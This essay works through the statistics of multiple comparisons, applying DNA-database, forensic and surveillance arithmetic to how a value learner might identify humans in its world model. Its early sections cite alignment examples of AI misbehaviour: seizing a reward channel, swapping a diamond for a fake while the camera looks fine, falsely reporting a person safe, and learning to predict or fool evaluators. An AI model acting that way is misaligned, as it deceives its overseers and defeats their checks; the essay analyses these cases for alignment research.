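# Multiple comparisons when a value learner searches its world model for the humans

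## Why does an AI have to search for "the humans" at all?

A value learner is an AI system that infers from evidence what people want and then acts on it. The idea comes from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and it appeals because nobody has to write human values down as a formula. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a current version that learns explicit specifications of values from human demonstrations. The engineers who build such systems choose by hand whose demonstrations or ratings go into the data. But a learner whose goal concerns people in the world, including people who never rated anything, has to work out for itself which things in its model of the world are those people.

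A value learner that looks for the humans in its world model is running a wide search, and a search that tests enough wrong candidates will find some that fit the evidence by luck. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. Forensic scientists face it when they run a DNA profile from a crime scene through a large database, as do particle physicists when they look for a bump anywhere in a broad range of energies, and both fields have developed corrections. No published work appears to apply those corrections to a value learner's search as a whole, though alignment researchers have described many of the parts.

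### Why the goal cannot be about sensor readings

An AI has to search for the humans because a goal defined by its sensor input, such as a reward signal or a camera image of smiling faces, can be met without the outcome its designers want. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with such a goal behaves as intended only until it can take control of its reward channel, after which faking the input is the surest way to meet the goal. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that runs the machinery of a vault holding a diamond. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan and carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to human judges. A plan that keeps the diamond safe and a plan that swaps it for a fake can produce the same video, and so get the same score.

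The goal therefore has to concern the diamond, or the people, and an AI can only represent such things in its world model, its internal account of what exists and how it behaves. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) formulates a world model for mathematicians as the probabilities that hidden states of the world produce particular observations, together with a rule for how actions change the state. Observations are a noisy and lossy function of the state, so many different states can produce the same camera image. A goal distinguishes between those states only if it is defined over states.

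Soares gives an example in which an operator's friend must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him somewhere dangerous, report that he is safe, and spend the savings on the operator. An operator who trusts the report may prefer the second option based on what he observes, but hardly anyone would prefer it if they knew the facts.

### Finding one mind's concepts in another mind's model

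Moving the goal into the world model raises a new difficulty, which John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes. People care about trees, cars, and the happiness of strangers they will never meet. These are latent variables in a person's own model of the world, meaning things the person infers rather than observes. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the AI's model, if any, correspond to them. Sometimes none do, as when a person values the happiness of ghosts.

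Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), gives a less fanciful example. Many psychologists think depression is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another, although people talk about it as if it were one hidden condition. An AI that modelled each of those phenomena in detail might have no single variable for depression to reduce. It could still learn the wrong goal of convincing people that depression has been cured.

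Ontology identification is the task of locating a concept inside a model built from different parts. An ontology is the set of things that a model treats as existing. Soares explains the task with a machine whose job is to make diamond. The programmers think of matter as made of atoms, so they label training outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds atoms in the machine's world model. Later the machine develops a better physics of protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool may now find no carbon anywhere. Every outcome in the new model then scores the same, and the machine's choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist somewhere. A sensible system would conclude that a nucleus with six protons is a carbon atom, but the original tool has no step for doing this.

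Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on alignment, notes that having the machine ask its programmers can run into the same problem, because the machine also needs a definition of "programmer" that still works after the change of physics. The mismatch can also arise without any new physics. Christiano and colleagues imagine a person whose model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack", and an AI whose model has a separate variable for whatever occupies each point in space. The translation between these models is short, because it only has to check every point until it finds the diamond. A translation for "the humans" would be much longer, and nobody knows how to write it.

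A commenter on the Arbital article doubts that this is a serious obstacle, calling it an artefact of the diamond example, which tempts people to define things by hand. The commenter argues that whatever process first taught the AI what a programmer is could teach it again under the new physics. This is a fair objection to hand-written definitions, but the AI would still have to search, because learning what a word refers to from perceptions means weighing possible referents against those perceptions.

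*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) is more encouraging. It points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must rule out nearly all possible referents before they hear the word. Today's neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people can recognise. The paper then proves when a concept in one model must have a counterpart in another. Suppose two models make the same predictions about two observable things, such as two distant portions of a gas, and each model's latent variables account for everything the two portions have in common. The first model's latent variable is then guaranteed to be a function of the second's if and only if each portion alone is enough to determine the first's. Temperature qualifies, because a thermometer would read the same in either portion. Whether "the humans" qualifies is an open question. If the learner's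 model already represents people roughly as people do, the search is short. Otherwise the learner may have to try an enormous number of combinations.

### The evidence, and what else fits it

A candidate in such a search is an entity in the world model together with a decoding rule, which is a way of reading physical or internal states as the entity's observations, actions or data. It matches if it fits the evidence well enough to pass the learner's test.

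The most direct way to teach a system what humans are is to show it scenes and label the ones that contain people. Soares retells a classic parable about how this goes wrong. A classifier seemed to have learned to spot tanks hidden among trees, but it had learned to tell dark photographs from bright ones, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one.

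Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a person's preferences from their recorded behaviour. These methods normally assume that the person acts close to optimally, though *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) relaxes this assumption to cover people who are still learning. Even so, Levine notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model and a goal. The methods also start from a record that somebody has already marked as a person's actions, but a value learner searching its world model has to discover which physical events are actions and who performed them.

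Brain data may not settle the matter. A reader commenting on *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay about inferring a full account of human goals from behaviour, objects that brain data needs interpreting too, and that pointing at "the human" is hard in the first place. The last kind of evidence is causal contact with the AI itself. Arbital suggests that a system might identify its programmers as the agents that caused its code, whatever they turn out to be made of.

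All of this evidence also fits things other than the humans. A single operator who types the commands and supplies the labels fits much of it. So does a company, which takes in information, makes decisions, and caused the AI's code about as much as any programmer did. The line between these and "the humans" is also blurry in practice. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 alignment papers and found that 91% named no specific group of humans whose values the AI should follow. One paper that did name a group described its procedure as aligning GPT-3, an early language model, with the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers".

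A video archive contains the behaviour of everyone in it, so it can pass a test based only on behaviour, even though a recording has no wishes. Simulated people are a subtler case. Smart and colleagues found studies that already use simulated humans in place of real ones, and Soares warns that a powerful system might simulate its operators to predict what they would decide with more time to think. Its world model would then contain both the real operators and the simulated ones.

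A learner can also mistake the feedback channel for what the feedback is about. In Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, one person puts objects on a pedestal and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. She slips on a banana peel and hits the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The concept "strawberry" can't explain that label, but "whatever gets the button pressed" explains it along with all the correct labels, so a learner judging on predictive accuracy alone would favour the wrong concept. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally under all changes of conditions gives the evaluator's answers instead of its own beliefs. The proof assumes that the agent and the evaluator share the same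 variables, so it concerns honest reporting and not the search for referents, but in both problems mistakes in the feedback favour an agent that predicts the feedback itself.

These wrong answers fit because they resemble people or depend on them. Others can fit by chance. For example, a decoding rule might read the leftward drift of a dust grain in a sunbeam as "yes" and its rightward drift as "no". Almost every grain's movements will fail to match a record of a real person's choices, but with enough grains and enough decoding rules, one grain will match under one of the rules.

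### Ten heads in a row

If someone tosses a coin ten times and gets ten heads, the p-value is 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if nothing unusual is going on, which here means that the coin is fair. This is different from the probability that the coin is fair.

To get at that, one needs an alternative. Suppose the coin might have two heads, in which case ten heads are certain. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, here 1 divided by 1/1,024, or 1,024. Bayes' rule then has a simple form:

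posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the coin came from a bag with one two-headed coin and 99 fair ones, the prior odds that it is two-headed are 1 to 99. After ten heads the odds are 1,024 to 99, a little over 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91%. That probability would be different if the bag had held a different mix of coins.

Large ratios are awkward to multiply, so we can take their base-2 logarithms and add them as bits of evidence. The ratio of 1,024 is ten bits, one for each head. Ten bits multiply the odds by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. Single probabilities can also be measured in bits. Levine defines an observer's surprise at an event as minus the logarithm of the probability the observer gave it, so ten heads from a supposedly fair coin come to ten bits of surprise.

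If someone tosses each of a thousand fair coins ten times, the chance that at least one comes up heads every time is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^1,000, or about 62%. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024 for a coin chosen in advance. But if the person picks out a coin because it came up heads ten times, the calculation has to include the other 999.

### A billion candidates

In the running example, the value learner searches through a billion wrong candidates (N = 10^9), each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching the evidence by coincidence (p = 10^-6). The real humans are also among the candidates and are certain to match. A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of a million, or about twenty bits, which is as impressive as twenty heads in a row. If the learner finds a match, how far should it trust it?

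Nobody has measured N or p for a real system, and these values are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. N counts the wrong candidates that the search effectively examines, whether or not it lists them. A learner that gradually adjusts a decoding rule until it fits never lists a billion candidates, but it has still selected one rule from all those it could have reached.

The example is also simplified in that it has only one right answer. Soares asks whether children, animals, future people and past people count, and leaves the question to philosophy. Arbital uses the example of a chimpanzee. Once a model describes persons as arrangements of brain parts, somebody has to decide whether a creature with a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language is still a person. The boundary of "the humans" is unclear, and several slightly different candidates could all be acceptable.

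Counting the wrong candidates is no easier. Sandgren's *Thought and Talk in a Generous World* discusses the problem of the many, the philosophical puzzle that wherever there is one cat, there are very many cat-like candidates, such as the cat with and without a particular loose hair. Sandgren argues that this abundance does not stop anyone from thinking about a particular cat. It does make the candidates hard to count. Humanity minus one skin cell is hardly a separate candidate, since it will match or fail along with humanity, and the number of decoding rules has no natural limit, because one can always write a longer one. The billion is best read as the number of candidates different enough to match or fail independently. Giving them all the same p is also a simplification, since a real search would include both candidates that nearly fit and candidates with almost no chance of fitting.

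## How many wrong candidates will match by chance?

The expected number of false matches is the number of wrong candidates multiplied by the probability that each one matches:

expected false matches = Np

In the running example, the expected number of wrong candidates that match by chance is 10^9 × 10^-6, or 1,000. A learner that checks every candidate will find about 1,001 matches on average, only one of which is the real humans.

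The probability of at least one false match takes another step. Each wrong candidate fails the test with probability 1 − p. If the candidates match or fail independently, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so

probability of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−Np). For the billion candidates, the probability of no false match has more than 400 zeros after the decimal point before its first nonzero digit. Np is the safer of the two formulas because it holds even when candidates tend to match together, while the other assumes that they match independently.

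People who run DNA databases use the same arithmetic. Laurent, Burgers and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives*, criticise laboratories that apply one fixed standard for a match, because a standard that works for 100,000 profiles will let through far too many false matches in a much larger database. They propose that a laboratory decide how many false matches it can tolerate and divide that by the number of comparisons to find how rare a chance match has to be. In simulated searches set up to produce ten false matches, the averages in five populations ranged from 8.8 to 10.7. The simulated profiles came from the same genetic model as the thresholds, so these results test the arithmetic more than the genetic model.

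For a search through a billion wrong candidates, the formulas give:

| Chance-match probability (p) | Bits of evidence in a match | Expected false matches | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 20 | 1,000 | almost certain |
| 10^-8 | 27 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 10^-9 | 30 | 1 | 63% |
| 10^-10 | 33 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10^-12 | 40 | 0.001 | 0.1% |

### Thousands of comparisons inside one

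These sums are easy if you know N, but N is easy to undercount. *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates* (Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann, 2024) describes an examiner who wants to know whether a suspect's wire cutter cut a wire from a crime scene. Tiny flaws in a blade leave parallel scratches on whatever it cuts. The examiner cuts a sheet of the same metal with the tool and compares the scratches on the sheet with those on the end of the wire. Nobody knows which part of the blade cut the wire, so the examiner slides one pattern along the other and looks for the best fit.

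In their example, an examiner compares a 2 mm wire with a 15 mm blade. The wire fits along the blade 7.5 times without overlapping, and the blade has two sides, which makes 15 comparisons. Software that moves the pattern one pixel at a time makes about 40,000 comparisons, but the examiner still reports a single conclusion.

If each comparison has a 2% chance of producing a false match, the chance of at least one is 18.3% over 10 comparisons, about 26% over the 15 in the example, and 86.7% over 100. To keep it below 10%, an examiner could make at most five comparisons. The figure of 40,000 does not belong in the formula, because moving a pattern by one pixel hardly changes the comparison. Vanderplas and colleagues place the effective number of comparisons between 15 and 40,000.

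The 2% is the weakest part of the calculation. It pools three studies of bullet and firing-pin marks, with rates from 0.45% to 7.24%, because the team found no such study of wire cuts. In *Hidden Multiple Comparisons Increase Forensic Error Rates*, a talk on the same work, Vanderplas (2025) calls 2% probably too low for wires, whose scratch patterns are shorter and depend more on the angle of the cut. The firearm figures are also in doubt. In *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024) reviewed the studies that test examiners on samples of known origin and concluded that examiners' error rates "remain unknown". The wire-cut paper therefore shows how fast an error rate grows with the number of comparisons, but not how often real examiners make errors on wires.

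A measured error rate may already include the sliding. In *A reproducible pipeline for extracting representative signals from wire cuts*, Lin and Hofmann (2024) made 120 scans of wires cut by five tools of the same model and used software to score every pair at its best alignment. With one threshold, the software wrongly matched under 5% of the pairs from different sources and missed about 23% of the true matches. A stricter threshold brought the false matches below 1% but missed about 40% of the true ones. Because these rates describe the best alignment, multiplying them by the number of alignments would count the search twice. The running example leaves out missed matches, since it assumes that the real humans always pass.

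### Trying decoding rules

Vanderplas and colleagues write only about forensics, but a value learner does something similar when it tries one decoding rule after another on the same entity. Suppose the evidence is a sequence of twenty yes-or-no choices by a real person. A dust grain that drifts left or right at random has a 1/2^20 chance, or about one in a million, of matching the whole sequence from any given starting moment. If decoding rules can also differ in their starting moment, a grain that has drifted a million times provides about a million places to start, and a thousand such grains provide about a billion.

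The expected number of false matches is about 950. This can be calculated by counting every combination of grain and starting moment, or by counting only the thousand grains and working out how often a grain matches at its best starting moment. Multiplying the thousand grains by the one-in-a-million probability gives 0.001, which is wrong because that probability applies to a single combination of grain and starting moment. If the rule may also swap the meanings of left and right, the number of combinations doubles. One remedy is to penalise rules that take longer to describe.

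Stretches that begin at neighbouring moments overlap, so their matches are not independent. If the person said yes twenty times in a row, a grain that drifts left 21 times in a row matches twice, from two neighbouring starting moments. One grain with a million starting moments produces 0.95 matches on average, whatever the twenty answers were. But matches to twenty yeses come in clumps, so the chance of at least one match is about 38%, compared with about 61% for a record whose end never repeats its beginning.

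### One profile or any pair?

In 2001 Kathryn Troyer, an analyst at Arizona's state crime laboratory, noticed that two felons in its DNA database matched at nine of the 13 loci, the chromosome locations that forensic laboratories compared. According to the Los Angeles Times article *FBI resists scrutiny of 'matches'* (2008), one man was black and the other white, so they did not appear to be related. *The Rarity of DNA Profiles* (Weir, 2007) cites an estimate that their shared profile had a probability of 1 in 754 million, yet the database held only 65,493 people.

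Those people make about 2.14 billion pairs (65,493 × 65,492 / 2). Each pair has a 1 in 754 million chance of matching, so the expected number of matches is 2.8, and the probability of at least one is about 94%. If the police had instead compared a single crime-scene profile of that rarity with everyone in the database, the chance of a coincidental match would have been about 1 in 11,500. With all 13 loci, the chance would be smaller still. Ge, Eisenberg and Budowle (2012) put it at 1 in 10 million for one full profile searched against 100 million people, in *Developing criteria and data to determine best options*.

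Weir compares this to birthdays. A group of 23 people contains 253 pairs, and more likely than not, at least two of the people share a birthday. The chance that anyone else shares one particular person's birthday is much lower.

A defence lawyer later got a court to order a full search of the Arizona database. It found 122 pairs that matched at exactly nine loci, 20 at ten, one at eleven and one at twelve. The mathematician Keith Devlin took the results as a dramatic contradiction of the official statistics. The forensic mathematician Brenner (2007), in *Arizona DNA Database Matches*, replied that Devlin had confused the number of people with the number of pairs. Brenner added that the search accepted a match at any nine of the 13 loci, which can be chosen in 715 ways. About one in 13.66 unrelated pairs match at a typical locus, so about one in 22 billion match at a particular nine and differ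 at the other four. Multiplying the number of pairs in the database by the 715 choices gives 1.5 trillion comparisons and an expected 68 nine-locus matches, a little over half of the 122 found.

The simple calculation does worse for closer matches. It predicts about two pairs matching at ten loci and 0.05 at eleven, but the search found 20 and one. Brenner suspects that the extra matches come from relatives, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the pairs matching at eleven and twelve loci were related. Weir gives the probability of a match at all 13 loci as 2 × 10^-14 for unrelated people and 5 × 10^-6 for full siblings, so one pair of siblings adds as much to the expected number of full matches as 250 million unrelated pairs. These figures include a deliberately cautious allowance for shared ancestry, which also leads Weir's model to predict more than 500 nine-locus matches in Arizona,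 over four times the actual number.

A value learner that looks for the people who type its commands compares one record with each of N candidates, as police do with a crime-scene profile, so it makes N comparisons. A learner that looked for any two things in its world model that behave like a person and a helper would be comparing pairs. A billion candidates make about 5 × 10^17 pairs, and if one pair in a million matches by chance, there will be about 500 billion false matches. This is a reason to use the AI's own causal history as evidence, because that history fixes one member of the pair.

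### Any fifteen of a thousand

The factor can be far larger than Brenner's 715 when a test allows more ways to match. Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a system that monitors 1,000 yes-or-no attributes of each person, such as visits to particular places. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The probability of matching 15 attributes named in advance is 0.005^15, or about 3 × 10^-35, but the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000.

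There are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000. Multiplying this by the probability of matching all 15 attributes in a given set gives 0.02, the average number of complete sets an innocent person matches. A few people account for most of these matches, because someone who matches 20 attributes matches 15,504 different sets of 15. Pollanen avoids this double counting by counting the attributes each person matches. The average is five, and the number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events. The probability of matching 15 or more is 0.000226, so the system flags about 226 people in a city of a million innocent people.

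The critical population is the size at which a search should expect about one false match. Here it is 1/0.000226, or about 4,400 people. Pollanen also derives a formula for how it grows. If λ is the average number of coincidental matches per person and the threshold is c times λ, then up to a constant factor

critical population ≈ √λ × e^(λD), where D = c ln c − c + 1

With λ = 5 and c = 3, D is about 1.3 and the formula gives a critical population of roughly 1,500. That is too low by a factor of three, but the formula is more useful for seeing how changes to the system affect the result. If the system monitors 2,000 attributes and requires 30 matches, λ doubles while c stays the same, and the critical population rises to about 4 million. If it monitors 2,000 attributes but still requires only 15 matches, it flags about 8% of innocent people.

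Pollanen's conclusion that surveillance systems must fail as their data grow, even if the threshold is adjusted, is right when the threshold stays fixed or rises too slowly. But when the attributes are independent and the threshold rises in proportion to their number, the critical population grows exponentially under the formula, which allows a larger search. The drawback is that real targets must also match that many attributes.

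Pollanen calls a search sparse when the expected number of false matches is far below one, and dense when it is far above one. Searching a million people for a full DNA profile with a match probability of 10^-12 is very sparse, with 10^-6 expected false matches. Pollanen uses this difference to explain a long dispute about whether searching a database weakens a DNA match. The running example is dense because its critical population is a million candidates and the learner searches a thousand times as many.

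### What independence assumes

Pollanen's figures assume independence between people and between attributes. If each person's own probability stays the same, dependence between people usually makes a false alert less likely, not more likely as Pollanen writes. At the extreme, a million people who always did the same things would trigger either no false alerts or a million of them. The average would still be 226, but the chance of any false alert would be only 0.0226%. In a value learner's search, near-copies of one candidate, such as humanity minus one skin cell, would likewise tend to match all together or not at all.

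Dependence between attributes is a bigger problem, because it makes very high numbers of matches more common without changing the average. Pollanen gives a rough estimate for a system that tracks 10,000 map cells in a city. Because neighbouring cells are correlated, they carry about as much information as 64 independent cells, and the critical population falls from 1,560 to about 7. The effect can be smaller in real data. In census records of 30,162 people with 15 attributes, 5.9% matched on six or more, while a model that assumed independence predicted 3.7%. For eight or more, the model's prediction was slightly too high.

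A value learner could easily end up with a test of this kind. A test that required every human trait would reject many humans, since newborns can't speak and sleeping people don't answer questions. The designers might instead list 1,000 human-like traits and accept anything that has enough of them. With Pollanen's numbers and a threshold of 15, a billion wrong candidates would produce about 226,000 false matches. If the traits were independent, raising the threshold to 24 would bring that number below one.

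But human-like traits come in bundles. An animal that walks probably also eats, sleeps and avoids injury. Suppose the 1,000 traits form 50 bundles of 20, and a wrong candidate has a 0.5% chance of having all the traits in any given bundle and otherwise has none of them. Wrong candidates still average five traits each, but one bundle is now enough to pass a threshold of 15, and 22% of them have at least one. A threshold of 24 requires two bundles, which 2.6% of them have, so about 26 million still pass.

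## If a candidate matches, how likely is it to be the right one?

In the running example, a wrong candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of matching the evidence. Concluding from this that a matching candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong is the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability of a match given that the candidate is wrong with the probability that the candidate is wrong given a match.

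### Two ways to misread a match

Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, give the trial of Sally Clark as an example. An English jury convicted Clark of murdering her two babies after a medical expert testified that the chance of both dying from natural causes was 1 in 73 million. Statisticians have criticised the figure, but even a correct figure would not have been the probability that Clark was innocent. It is also very rare for a mother to murder two babies, and the jury needed to know how likely the two explanations were relative to each other. An appeal court later quashed the conviction.

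*Statistical Issues*, a chapter of the US National Research Council's 1996 report on DNA evidence, describes the opposite mistake, the defence fallacy. Suppose about 100 people in a city share the profile from a crime scene. A defence lawyer argues that the suspect is one of the 100, so the probability that the suspect left the sample is only 1%. This argument ignores whatever evidence led the police to the suspect. Similar evidence is very unlikely to exist for the other 99.

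A value learner commits the prosecutor's fallacy if a match makes it 99.9999% sure that it has found the humans. It commits the defence fallacy if it reasons that about a thousand wrong candidates also match, so no match can have more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being right. If one of the matching candidates had a second, independent piece of evidence in its favour, with a likelihood ratio of a million, its odds would rise from 1:1,000 to 1,000:1.

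### The island problem

If the match is the only evidence, the candidate has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being the right one. Forensic statisticians derive this probability from a puzzle about an island with N + 1 inhabitants, one of whom has committed a murder. The murderer left a trace that reveals a characteristic that each innocent islander has with probability p. The police arrest an islander at random, who turns out to have the characteristic. The problem is to find the probability that this suspect is guilty.

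With no other evidence, every islander is equally likely to be the murderer, so the prior odds on the suspect are 1 to N. A guilty suspect is certain to match and an innocent one matches with probability p, so the likelihood ratio is 1/p. Bayes' rule gives

posterior odds = (1/N) × (1/p) = 1/(Np)

and turning the odds into a probability gives

probability of guilt = 1/(1 + Np)

Counting gives the same answer. The murderer matches, as do an expected Np innocent islanders, and nothing distinguishes the suspect from the others who match.

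Mortera and Dawid use an island with 100 innocent people and a p of 0.004. The prosecutor's fallacy would put the probability of guilt at 1 − p, or 99.6%. The correct figure is 1/(1 + Np), which is 1/1.4, or 71%. In the running example Np is 1,000, so a match is right with probability 1/1,001. The prior odds of one to a billion amount to 30 bits of evidence against the candidate, and the match provides only 20 bits in its favor. If p were 10^-9, the probability would be 50%, and if p were 10^-12, it would be 99.9%.

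The puzzle came from a criminal case in California. A jury convicted a couple who fitted eyewitness descriptions that, by the prosecution's estimate, only one couple in 12 million would fit. The state's Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 1968 after working out how likely it was that a second matching couple existed, given that at least one did. On Mortera and Dawid's island, a version of that reasoning gives a 90% probability of guilt. This is too high because the reasoning uses only the fact that somebody matches. But the police have learned that the murderer matches and that a randomly chosen islander matches, and both are more likely if the characteristic is common.

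The probability of guilt therefore depends on how the police find the suspect. If they test one islander after another until somebody matches, and keep no record of how many they tested, the probability is 82%. A search that continues until it succeeds reveals less about how common the characteristic is than a match in a single random arrest. The difference is negligible in the running example, 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,001.

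Uncertainty about p makes more difference. *Forensic identification* (Slooten and Meester, 2017) describes a case with 10 million innocent people and a p of 10^-8, where the formula gives a 91% probability of guilt. If the standard deviation of the estimate of p is as large as the estimate itself, the probability falls to 83%. In the learner's case, the real humans match whatever p is, so the formula needs the average value of p, and a small chance of a high value can account for most of that average. Suppose a learner is 99.9% sure that p is 10^-12 but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that it is 10^-6. The average is about 10^-9. If the learner tests one of the billion candidates at random and it matches, the probability that it is the humans is about 50%, compared with 99.9% if p were certain to be 10^-12.

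### Does a search weaken a match?

In 1972 someone murdered Diana Sylvester, a nurse in San Francisco. According to Washington Monthly's *DNA's Dirty Little Secret* (2010), police reopened the case in 2003 and ran a degraded DNA profile through a database of 338,000 convicted offenders. It matched one person, John Puckett. The jury heard that a random person would have a 1 in 1.1 million chance of matching. Puckett's lawyers wanted to tell the jury that a search of that size had about a one in three chance of producing a coincidental match. The judge called this figure "essentially irrelevant" and barred it, along with any mention of the database search. The jury convicted Puckett.

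Statisticians had been arguing for years about which figure a jury should hear. In 1992 the National Research Council advised laboratories to treat a database match only as a lead, then test additional loci and tell the jury only about those results. In 1996 the Council replaced this with a simpler rule. An expert should report np instead of p, where p is the match probability and n is the number of profiles in the database. An expert who prefers likelihood ratios should divide 1/p by n.

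The National Academies chapter defends the rule by comparing a database search to tossing twenty coins over and over until they all come up heads. The Council's calculation assumes that the person who left the sample is not in the database, and under that assumption the probability of a match is at most np. Pawitan (2022), in *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories*, compares a database search to a card trick. Revealing the ten of diamonds is impressive if the magician set it aside before a spectator named it, but not if he looked through the deck for it afterwards.

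Balding and Donnelly (1996), in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified*, argued that a search makes a match slightly stronger evidence, provided that only one person in the database matches. The evidence then includes the fact that everyone else in the database does not match, which rules them out as the source. Leaving aside relatives and laboratory error, the likelihood ratio is

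(1/p) × 1/(probability that the source is outside the database, if it is not the suspect)

The second factor is never less than one. Balding and Donnelly imagine searching a database of everyone on earth. If exactly one person matches, that person must be the source, but the Council's reasoning would make the match worthless because the search was certain to find one. They also imagine a defence lawyer whose client the police matched without a search. If searching weakened the evidence, the lawyer could demand a search of the database and then argue that finding no other matches had weakened the case. Balding and Donnelly accept that the overall case against someone found by a search is often weak, because there may be little other evidence.

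In 1999 the statistician Anders Stockmarr defended dividing by n. As Mortera and Dawid summarise his argument, nobody could have hypothesised that this particular person was the source before the search picked them out. An expert should therefore test a hypothesis that was available in advance, that the source is somewhere in the database. The likelihood ratio for that hypothesis is about 1/(np). Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches*, replied that the Council had asked the wrong question, and Balding (2002), in *The DNA database search controversy*, argued that Stockmarr was wrong as well.

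Both likelihood ratios are correct, but they belong to different hypotheses with different prior odds. An example from Slooten and Meester shows how this works. A database holds 100,000 people, the match probability is one in 10 million, and there is a 20% chance that the source is in the database. Exactly one person matches. If everyone in the database was equally likely to be the source beforehand, the two calculations are:

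| Hypothesis | Prior odds | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source is in the database | 1 to 4 | 100 | 25 to 1 |
| This person is the source | 1 to 500,000 | 12.5 million | 25 to 1 |

Once there is a single match, the two hypotheses are equivalent, so they must have the same posterior odds. Dawid pointed out in 2001 that the change in the prior odds exactly cancels the change in the likelihood ratio. Meester and Sjerps (2003), in *The evidential value in the DNA database search controversy*, also resolved the dispute by comparing posterior odds. *DNA database matches* (2020) treats the mathematics as settled and the choice of ratio as dependent on which question someone started with.

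Combining the prior odds for one hypothesis with the likelihood ratio for the other is still an easy mistake to make. Pawitan objects to both sides and proposes multiplying 1/p by the odds that the source is in the database, which gives 2.5 million to 1 in the example above. But this combines prior odds for the whole database with a likelihood ratio for one person. As the odds that the match is right, the result is too high by a factor of 100,000.

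### Puckett's odds

The one-in-three figure in Puckett's case comes from dividing 338,000 by 1.1 million, which gives 0.31, the expected number of coincidental matches if nobody in the database was the source. The probability of at least one such match is slightly lower, at 26%. Washington Monthly calls one in three the "actual chance of a false match", which a reader could easily mistake for the chance that Puckett was innocent.

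To find the probability that Puckett was guilty, we have to estimate how likely it was, before the search, that the killer was in the database. If that was 50%, and everyone in the database was equally likely to be the killer, the posterior odds of his guilt are 1/0.31, or a little over 3 to 1, which is a probability of about 76%. Starting from 20% gives 45%, and starting from 90% gives 97%. None of these is close to the certainty someone might infer from the figure of one in 1.1 million.

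The calculation should count only the people in the database who could have left the sample. The sample was semen, and the murder took place in 1972, more than thirty years before the search, so women and people who were small children at the time should be excluded. If 100,000 people remained, the expected number of coincidental matches would be 0.09, and the starting figure of 50% would give about 92%. The calculation could also understate the chance of a coincidence. The laboratory could read only five and a half of the usual 13 markers clearly and relied on inconclusive readings for two more, one of which had three possible interpretations. If the police would have accepted a match under any of the three, and the 1 in 1.1 million covers only one of them, the expected number of coincidental matches would be nearly three times as high.

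Other evidence would shift the odds again. Puckett had convictions from 1977 for raping two women and sexually assaulting a third, and all three testified. In his favor, none of the 26 fingerprints from the apartment were his, and there was evidence about an earlier suspect, which the judge barred. The judge was right that one in three is not the probability of innocence, but the figure was relevant because the size of the database helps determine how much a match should count. Ayres and Nalebuff, in *The Rule of Probabilities*, argue that juries should hear the probability that the matching person is the source, because the other figures give only part of the answer. The National Academies chapter suggests that an expert who uses Bayes' rule should show the results for a range of priors and let the jurors choose. A value learner has no jury to choose a prior, so it needs its own.

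### Which question does a value learner ask?

A value learner might ask whether there are any humans in some part of its world model, for example in a sealed building or on a distant planet. For this question a correction for the search is appropriate. Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic Identification*, a paper about searching databases for an offender's relatives, show that if every candidate has the same prior, the likelihood ratio for "the person we want is on this list" is the average of the likelihood ratios of everyone on the list. When each match has a ratio of 1/p and everything else has a ratio of zero, this works out as

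likelihood ratio = number of matches / expected number of false matches

In the running example, the learner expects 1,000 matches if there are no humans and 1,001 if there are. Finding 1,001 matches gives a likelihood ratio of 1.001, which is almost no evidence. The number of false matches would typically vary by about 32 in either direction, so one more would be impossible to notice. If p is 10^-10, the learner expects only 0.1 false matches, and a single match multiplies the odds that humans are present by ten.

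Usually, though, a value learner already has good reason to think that humans exist, and the question is which candidate they are. It then needs a posterior probability for every candidate. The formula in Slooten and Meester's 2012 paper is

probability of candidate i = π_i r_i / (π_0 + π_1 r_1 + π_2 r_2 + … )

Here π_i is the prior probability that candidate i is the referent, and r_i is the likelihood ratio from testing it. The sum includes every candidate on the list, and π_0 is the prior probability that the referent is not on the list. If all the candidates have equal priors and the referent is certainly on the list, each of k matching candidates has a probability of 1/k of being the referent.

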